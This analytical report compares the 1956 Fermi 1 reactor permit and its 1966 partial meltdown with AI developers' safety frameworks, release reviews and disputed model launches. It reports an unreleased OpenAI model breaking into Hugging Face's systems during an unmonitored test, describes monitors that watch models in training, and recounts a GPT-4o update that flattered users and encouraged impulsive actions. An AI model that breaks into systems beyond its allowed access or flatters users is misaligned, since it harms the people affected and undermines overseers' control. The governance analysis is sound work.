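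The plates appear to have been a late safety addition that answered one of the reviewers' concerns, since the cone dealt with the panel's 1956 worry about a second critical mass. This gives indirect support to retellings in which PRDC fitted the plates because its safety reviewers urged it to, but it does not show that the reviewers chose them. The panel did not ask for a cone or for zirconium plates, and Lochbaum, Touran and Tashimo do not mention any later request.

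The accident matched the worries of 1956 only in part.

| Worry in 1956 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Heat would raise the reactivity, as in EBR-I | The committee considered this resolved by 1962, and in the accident the core lost reactivity |
| Melted fuel would form a second critical mass | It did not, but only parts of two assemblies melted |
| The containment would fail after a violent release of energy | There was no violent release, so the accident did not test this |
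| A trivial detail would cause a surprise | A thin loose plate blocked the coolant |

Harvey Brooks's warning about surprises was the most accurate, but the prototype he proposed building at a remote site might not have revealed this weakness. It would have done so only if it had contained the same plates, which PRDC added to Fermi 1 three years after he wrote.

Blocked coolant channels were already a known danger. In July 1959, 13 of the 43 fuel elements in California's Sodium Reactor Experiment were damaged. *Investigation of Releases From Santa Susana Sodium Reactor Experiment in July, 1959* (Daniel, 2005) describes how residues of tetralin, an organic coolant that had got into the sodium, partly plugged the channels. The committee's 1962 letter lists a report on that accident as its last reference but does not discuss blockages. Staff at both reactors attributed high temperature readings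 to faulty instruments, and Lochbaum thinks the Fermi staff had less excuse. He also faults the design review for failing to ask what would happen if a plate came loose. Reviewers could have asked that without any new science, whereas the questions about EBR-I had needed years of experiments.

### Restart and closure

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved a restart on 18 December 1969, again at up to 200 megawatts. PRDC had put guards on the inlets of all the assemblies in the high-pressure part of the core, so that no single object could easily cover them. It had also installed a monitor for delayed neutrons, which certain fission products give off after leaving damaged fuel. A new computer system, the malfunction detection analyser, was designed to detect the kind of reactivity discrepancy that the operators had noticed but not understood. It was to compare the reactivity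 with the expected value every five seconds and warn of a gap as small as two cents, or two hundredths of the margin between steady power and prompt critical.

The approval covered only a demonstration that PRDC expected to take about six months. The committee thought that long operation after that, or a different type of fuel, might require a more general review.

In May 1970 about 200 pounds of sodium burst from a pipe and caused an explosion. The reactor restarted in July and reached 200 megawatts in October, seven years after its first chain reaction. By 1972 the original fuel was nearing the end of its life. On 27 August the AEC refused to extend the licence and ordered operations to stop, and PRDC began closing the plant in November. It completed nearly all the decommissioning work by October 1975, and the plant was officially retired at the end of the year.

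By the restart, the reactor had cost about 132 million dollars, three times PRDC's estimate at the 1957 hearing. PRDC had promised a hundred megawatts of electricity, but in the August 1966 run it had aimed for 33, with the reactor at half its licensed power. The project failed to show that private companies could build breeders commercially. The AEC did finally refuse to license a plant after its owners had spent so much on it, but by then the plant needed new fuel and had little future.

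### "We Almost Lost Detroit"

John Fuller, a reporter and playwright, made the accident famous with *We Almost Lost Detroit* (1975). He took the title from a remark by an unnamed person at the plant, and used the accident to attack nuclear power in general. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear still says that the melting nearly led to a catastrophe and that it proved the car workers' union right.

Detroit Edison answered with a book called *We Did Not Almost Lose Detroit*. Its officials said that Fuller had grossly exaggerated the dangers to write a polemic, according to *Did we really 'almost lose Detroit' in Fermi 1 mishap 50 years ago?* (2021), a repost of a Detroit Free Press article. People close to the project gave their own account of the melting and its hazards in *Fermi-I*. The company had led the consortium that built the reactor, so it was not neutral either.

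The records of 5 October show only that two of roughly a hundred assemblies partly melted, the reactivity fell, and the operators shut the reactor down. For the accident to endanger Detroit, much more fuel would have had to melt and collect into a compact mass, a new chain reaction would have had to release enough energy to break the containment, and the wind would have had to carry the radioactive material to the city.

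The measurements of radioactivity support the same conclusion. Daniel reports that between 1 and 10% of the caesium and iodine in the melted fuel passed into the sodium, and that none of that iodine was found in the gas above it. Iodine is one of the most dangerous products of a reactor accident because the body concentrates it in the thyroid gland. In experiments after the California accident, researchers released bubbles of iodine vapour six to ten feet deep in hot sodium. The sodium absorbed nearly all of the vapour, and at most about 1.5% reached the gas.

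Daniel was a paid expert for the defence in a lawsuit over the California reactor, and low releases at Fermi helped his side. He wrongly describes Fermi 1 as graphite-moderated. He also estimates that the equivalent of one whole fuel assembly melted, somewhat more than Lochbaum's figures imply. But he took the measurements from earlier reports, and Lochbaum, a critic of the industry, does not describe a large release either.

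Fuller still had a case. The plate could have blocked the same inlets with the reactor at 100 or 200 megawatts, when the fuel would have heated up much faster. For months afterwards the engineers could not be sure that moving the damaged fuel was safe. Fuller also quoted P. M. Murphy, a General Electric executive, who doubted that anyone could design an economical reactor to withstand the worst accident the laws of nature allow. These points show that a more serious accident was possible, but they do not support the claim in the book's title that one nearly happened on 5 October.

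### One outcome and the 1956 decision

Both sides of the dispute could find support in these events, because the panel's questions had answers, as the Commission had predicted, but part of the core later melted, as the critics had feared. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the commissioners were right to grant the permit.

The experiments succeeded, but one success can't show that the doubters were being unreasonable. Panel members had estimated the research's chances at between 50% and Brooks's 95%, so success was quite likely even on the lowest estimate. Someone who had thought the 50% and 95% estimates equally likely to be right beforehand should afterwards favour Brooks's by only about 66% to 34%.

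The absence of a disaster is even weaker evidence. If the chance of a catastrophic release over the reactor's life had been one in ten, which almost everyone would have found unacceptable, there would still have been a nine in ten chance of no such release. With a risk of one in ten thousand, the record would almost certainly have been the same. Decades of experience with many similar reactors might make it possible to distinguish between these risks, but Fermi 1 was the only reactor of its kind in the country.

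The melting happened within about ten months of the reactor first exceeding 1 megawatt, which suggests that local damage to the fuel was more likely than PRDC's designers had supposed. It is much weaker evidence of how often such damage would spread. The building that Harold Price's staff had relied on kept the radioactive material in, but it never had to withstand the violent release of energy that had worried the panel.

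It is fairer to judge the vote of 1 August 1956 by what the commissioners knew and what else they could have done than by how the reactor later behaved. The relaxed standard for the permit and the second review before fuel loading are both relevant to that judgment.

Other people also made decisions between the vote and the accident. PRDC's designers added the plates in 1959, the Safeguards Committee approved full power in 1964, and the plant's staff restarted the reactor in October 1966 without explaining the high temperatures. To blame the melting on the 1956 permit, a critic would have to show that issuing the permit later would have kept the loose plate out of the reactor or led the staff to take the thermocouple readings more seriously.

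## Who may stop a model: the rules AI developers wrote for themselves

The AEC's commissioners voted under an Act of Congress that specified who decided and, from 1957, what they had to publish. AI developers mostly wrote their own rules. Some governments now require large developers to publish a safety framework, but the companies still choose who reviews a model, who decides on it and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

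### From a joint board to published frameworks

Before any developer had published a framework, Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its own products. Board members from both companies reviewed powerful models before release, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On paper, this was a stronger check than most of those that followed, because some of the reviewers did not work for OpenAI. But Microsoft was not a disinterested reviewer, because it wanted many of the same releases. The companies also published no rules for the board comparable to the later frameworks, so outsiders could not tell what happened when its members disagreed.

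METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of published safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI's followed on 18 December, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. The framework created a Preparedness team to assess the risks and a Safety Advisory Group to review the team's work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve frameworks.

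Under these early frameworks, a company was meant to stop if a model reached a certain level of ability without certain protections in place. Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI promised not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk, a rule it later changed (Fortune, 2025).

### OpenAI: a group that advises and a Leadership that decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the framework's highest level for cyberattacks.

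The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" capability if it would create an unprecedented danger. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

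A model goes through up to two reviews. Staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as trials by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose others.

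OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's Leadership, who can approve or reject them. The group is made up of OpenAI's own leaders from different departments. The Safeguards Committee of 1956 could also only advise, but its members had other employers. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above Leadership and oversees these decisions. Under the 2023 framework the board could reverse them, and in September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power to stop a model lies outside management, but it is useful only if the committee hears of a disagreement before the release.

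OpenAI promises to document the reports made to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The framework has no separate rule for recording dissenting members' views. The group could therefore send Leadership a single recommendation without reporting a disagreement as wide as the one on the Safeguards Committee, where members' confidence ranged from 50% to 95%.

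For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may shorten or redact these to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what the law requires. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. It includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. It also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. PRDC's reviewers would have found such a list useful. But the document obliges OpenAI only to write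 the justification down, and the advisory group's recommendations inform it "as available and appropriate".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted soon after the 2025 update, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a serious weakness in a rule about release, because if "sufficiently minimize" has no agreed meaning, Leadership can reject the group's advice without clearly breaking the framework.

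The status of OpenAI's assessment staff is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. A reorganisation need not weaken the reviews, but the advisory group depends on the reports it receives, much as Harold Price's small division depended on PRDC and the AEC's laboratories.

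### Anthropic: two people sign

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's released models and some used only inside the company. It must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Experts at Anthropic draft the report. The company then collects criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. It sends the draft and the criticism to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it.

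The officer's duties include approving such decisions, so a refusal should stop a model. But the policy has no rules for handling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, or for appointing or removing the officer. Commissioner Murray lost the vote in 1956, but Strauss could not dismiss him. An officer whom the chief executive could replace is in a weaker position than Murray was.

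After approving a report, the two send it, with the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. This procedure is better than OpenAI's at bringing dissent to the top, because the criticism is sent with the report. But the board and the Trust normally receive both after the decision. They must approve a report beforehand only when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

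In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism of the company as long as they keep confidential information secret. Anthropic must commission a review without being asked only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) and the public version leaves out information a researcher would need to judge the risk.

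At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each report unredacted, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all of them to the full text. Anthropic said it changed this because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the policy rules out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

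Even before these changes, some critics argued that the Trust would not restrain the company much in practice. The new powers partly address this criticism, since trustees who suspect that a report is too optimistic can get a second opinion, but the trustees still have no general veto over a release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four large American developers published most of their rules in 2024 and 2025, and those rules generally give less detail about who decides.

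The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) once a model reaches certain levels of ability. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves the decision to senior managers, who consider the views of internal and outside researchers. Under this framework, Meta would not release high-risk models and would stop developing critical-risk ones. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, gives the decision to executive officers or their delegates and promises to pause development and deployment if the company cannot adequately reduce a risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 makes designated "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

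The table sets these arrangements beside the two more detailed ones. For the last four companies it gives the 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Reviewer | Decider | Appeal or veto | Duty to record dissent | Duty to publish | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders | Leadership | Board can reverse | Group's decision and reasoning, but no rule for minority views | Test results and reasons for major releases | Partly, and fully for Critical models |
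| Anthropic | Internal experts, with outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Internal criticism goes to board and Trust | Risk Reports, and analyses of much more capable models | Yes, for internal models that pose significantly greater risks |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare and review the safety case | Corporate governance body | None stated | None stated | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | Some large internal uses |
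| Meta | Research and product teams, with other experts | Senior managers | None stated | None stated | General intention to share information | Yes, at critical risk |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | None stated | None stated | Summary of tests | Yes, if it cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI | Designated risk owners | No separate body named | None stated | None stated | General intention to share results | Mainly release |

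At all six companies, management makes the first decision and no safety reviewer clearly has a veto, though Anthropic's officer comes closest to having one. "None stated" means that reviewers whose objections management rejects have no set way to appeal to someone who can overrule management. A company's directors can normally do so even if its framework doesn't mention that power.

### Clauses about rivals

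The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported that the update split safety experts, some of whom commended OpenAI for publishing it at all.

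The reasoning behind the clause is that once a dangerous ability is freely available, withholding it from one more product protects few people. The conditions also prevent the simplest kind of race. Two companies that both followed such a clause could not keep lowering their safety standards in response to each other, because each would have to keep its standards higher than the other's. A third company with no rules could still lead both to lower their standards towards its own.

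The test of overall risk can also let the total danger keep growing, because if five developers each add a small amount, each can truthfully report that its own contribution is minor. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. Its Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' releases as evidence, but no outside body has to agree.

Google DeepMind's framework has contained a looser version of the idea since February 2025. Under it, the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

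### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic went further and dropped its unconditional promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Under its earlier policy, it had to stop training or hold back a release if it could not keep that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this commitment on 24 February.

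The old commitment was already less strict than it sounded. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if the company found that it needed stronger safeguards and could not install them at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic had also changed its rules when they proved awkward. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval was a sensible response to rushed reviews, but the change also shows how easily a company can alter a rule that only it enforces.

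The more important difficulty was showing that a model was still safely below each threshold, which the policy relied on. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those judgments alone.

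Anthropic gave a different main reason for the change. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

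The policy therefore now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the most capable models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats the recommendations as goals and does not promise to meet them alone.

Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If only one competitor introduces a better protection at reasonable cost, Anthropic will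 make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises would rarely apply. The first requires clear evidence of a lead, which would be hard to get because frontier developers are usually close in capability and keep their unreleased models secret. The second would not apply if even one competitor were careless. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

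The argument about the least careful company has some merit, but every developer can regard itself as the responsible company that must not fall behind, and if they all do, none will stop. An unconditional promise to stop was also most valuable in the case that the new policy exempts, when stopping would mean falling behind developers that had not stopped. Giving up the promise before that case arose removed one reason for competitors and governments to believe that any developer would stop under those conditions.

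In exchange, the new policy calls for more candour. A promise to stop at a threshold gives the company a motive to find that its model is still below it. Under the present rules, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high and still go ahead, as long as it explains why. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought this useful. Its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that the Risk Reports let Anthropic signal when it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it continues. Such an admission would help governments more than a strained finding that the model was below the threshold, but it would protect the public only if a government acted on it.

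After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It would have had this freedom under any policy. The earlier policy had gone further by requiring it to pause in some circumstances.

### Stopping a training run

Most of the early rules were about release, though a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring protections against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself, it also determines how long the halt lasts.

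During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would extend the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and release.

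It also described a new rule for stopping work. Automated monitors watch the model's internal activity and its actions during training runs and tests that involve tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, and the people on duty can act without waiting for Leadership. Pausing a run is also much less disruptive than postponing a launch, since the run can often resume the same day. That may be why OpenAI was willing to delegate the decision. The rule applies only when there is a visible alarm, so it gives the teams no power over a planned run that they merely think is unwise.

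By late September OpenAI wanted something closer to a permit for frontier runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

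Under Anthropic's policy, if the company decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also explain how the company decided to start using the model. Both requirements apply after the model is in use, although the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve development decisions earlier.

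### Three weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 22 June. On 1 June its safety reviewers report that Heron could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company has built filters to block such help, but the reviewers have too few test results to give assurance that the filters work. They do not claim that the filters fail. Proper tests would take six weeks, until 13 July. The reviewers' finding is close to what the Safeguards Committee wrote about PRDC's reactor, but in Heron's case the next step is release to the public.

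At OpenAI, the report would go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group could not recommend release unless it was confident that the safeguards were sufficient. It would probably ask for the further tests. Under the framework, its recommendations should also be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it might suggest releasing Heron to a few vetted customers on 22 June and to everyone else after the tests.

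Leadership could then wait until July, accept the limited release (a conditional approval), or tell the testers to finish in three weeks (a compressed review). They could also reject the advice and release Heron to everybody on the planned date. That would be an override, and to stay within the framework Leadership would have to disagree with their own reviewers and conclude that the existing safeguards were enough. The board could reverse the decision if it learned of it in time.

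Employees could ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. The public would get the test results, a description of the filters and Leadership's reasons. OpenAI also promises to publish other facts about a model that were decisive in releasing it, but these would arguably not include an objection that Leadership had rejected. An accurate public report could therefore omit the reviewers' request for six more weeks.

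At Anthropic, the reviewers' finding would go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has said it will keep its protections against this kind of weapon at least as strong as its existing ones, so the two would have to decide whether they could claim that filters nobody had fully tested met this standard. The release could go ahead if both were satisfied, but should not if the officer refused to approve it.

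Their reasons would affect who else had a say. If a Risk Report was due and they argued mainly that rival models already offered the same help, the board and the Trust would have to approve the report first. If they argued instead that the risk itself was low, their own approval would be enough, even though the whole problem was thin evidence. The board and the Trust would receive the report and the internal criticism afterwards.

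Anthropic would have to publish an analysis with Heron's release if the model was significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, even if no Risk Report was due. The policy sets out internal criticism and notice to the board for Risk Reports, but does not specify whether these steps apply to such analyses. The trustees might hear of the dispute in one of their regular briefings.

They could also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic would ask for comments within 30 days, so even if the reviewers received the report on 1 June, their comments might not appear until 1 July, nine days after the launch. Reviewers who saw the dispute in the full report could mention it publicly unless the details were confidential. Without such a review, people outside Anthropic and the Trust would learn of the disagreement only if the company published it, a law required disclosure,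 or an employee spoke out.

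## Release decisions and safety advice, 2022 to 2025

Real releases have raised most of the difficulties in the Heron example, though rarely all at once. The decisions behind them are harder to reconstruct than the AEC's decision on PRDC, for which historians have the minutes, the panel's letter and the members' later explanations. Outsiders know about AI release decisions mostly from former insiders, unnamed employees, testimony in a lawsuit between business rivals, and the companies' own accounts. Few of the known cases are overrides in the strict sense.

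### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said Microsoft did this without the approval of the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. Kevin Roose reported Kokotajlo's allegation in the New York Times in June 2024, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*.

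A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company corrected itself. Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them later.

This is the best-documented bypass of the period, because a named former employee alleged it and the company then confirmed it. Nobody had asked the reviewers for advice before the tests, so there was none to reject. Their later approval suggests that they did not find the tests alarming, but a refusal at that point would have come too late to stop users seeing the results. Microsoft's mistaken denial suggests that it had to investigate before it knew which model it had been showing to the public.

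OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article summarises an excerpt from a book on OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* notes that Hagey relied on dozens of interviews with insiders.

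Hagey also writes that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned it had approved only one. This would be a serious failure of reporting, but it does not show that OpenAI bypassed the safety board, because the company may have held back the other two enhancements until the safety board had dealt with them.

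The AEC's commissioners were better placed in 1956 than OpenAI's directors were, because they had the Safeguards Committee's letter and its chairman was in the room. Altman's summary would have mattered much less if the directors had received the safety board's decisions directly.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

A year later there was a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Much of the evidence became public in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, argued that it had abandoned its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit company.

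Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified in a recorded deposition. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports her testimony that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she answered "no". Hagey's earlier book includes the same story and identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In it, Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had given no such clearance.

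Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on non-profit organisations, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That principle is sound, but Schizer did not witness what happened at OpenAI, so his answer is not evidence that Altman acted this way.

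Molo's version also conflicts with AI Directory's account of the same deposition, which says that Murati sent the model through the safety board anyway. AI Directory mainly lists AI products and is a weak source, but the step would have been natural for an executive who had just found that the lawyers had cleared nothing. If she did so, this was at most an attempted bypass that a senior manager stopped by checking a claim with a colleague. In that case the safeguard was her scepticism, because the procedure does not seem to have required the lawyers to put an exemption in writing.

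Murati is a fairly credible witness on this point. She now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI, but she did not support Altman's removal in November 2023. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) reports her testimony that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She also testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Her testimony leaves some room for an innocent explanation, because Altman could have misunderstood what a lawyer told him, and Murati could testify to what he said and what she believed, but not to what he was thinking.

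OpenAI's general response to the suit was that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The trial was about OpenAI's change from its original non-profit form, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati or whether GPT-4 Turbo had its review.

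### What the directors knew

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 belongs with these disputes, although it probably broke no rule. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a 2024 podcast quoted by Fortune (2024). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence alone would be weak, but it agrees with the account of Toner, who has no such connection to him. Both must be referring to the outside directors, since Altman and two colleagues also sat on the board.

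No published rule required the directors to approve a product, and OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for months, so the launch was neither an override nor a bypass. OpenAI's present chairman, Bret Taylor, answered Toner in 2024 by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. Toner disputed little of this. She had denied that a technical advance frightened the directors, and complained that Altman had withheld information for years.

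The complaint still bears on safety because OpenAI later gave its board the power to reverse management's release decisions, and directors can't use that power on releases they haven't heard of. Natasha McCauley, who resigned from the board after Altman's return, testified that OpenAI's structure was designed to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed its leaders to keep the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice.

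### Nine days for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first major model to go through OpenAI's written safety framework. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference.

Two months later the Washington Post published *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, which cited three unnamed people. They said members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

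An unnamed member of the preparedness team took a milder view, telling the newspaper that the team had completed the tests but that squeezing them into a single week was "not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI had held back some of the model's audio and video features for more safety work.

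In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal added details in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Its sources said the safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked up to twenty hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Those results showed the model was safe enough to release. An analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and talk them into dangerous acts.

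The employees' accounts agree that the review was compressed, though they differ about how bad it was. None of them said that the reviewers had advised against the release. The persuasion finding is potentially the most important, because it suggests that the hurry led to a wrong answer as well as tiring staff. However, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the safety report it published in August, put the model only slightly over the line between "low" and "medium" risk for persuasion. The framework allowed the release of medium-risk models, so the launch would have been permissible even on that rating.

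Like the date Cisler chose for PRDC's groundbreaking, the party invitation could reasonably lead people outside the review to conclude that nobody expected a refusal. But Cisler's reviewers had known the project for more than a year when they wrote their letter, while OpenAI's reviewers had about a week with the tests. Asking for more time would also have meant asking OpenAI to move an announcement timed to compete with Google's.

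OpenAI's safety reviews remained short after GPT-4o. In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* cited eight people familiar with the tests and reported that some testers had been given less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. Testers had been given six months with GPT-4, and one person who tested that model said some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. METR, an outside tester, had o3 for about three weeks and cautioned that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time.

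Both sides could be right about different kinds of test. A computer can run ten thousand fixed questions overnight, and adding computers makes this faster. Finding an ability that nobody thought to ask about takes longer, because people have to try things, notice something odd and follow it up. Harvey Brooks had made much the same distinction about the research on PRDC's reactor.

### Testers who thought a model felt wrong

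The objections that developers override are sometimes only testers' impressions. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of such a case on 2 May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

A week earlier, OpenAI had updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to the company, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

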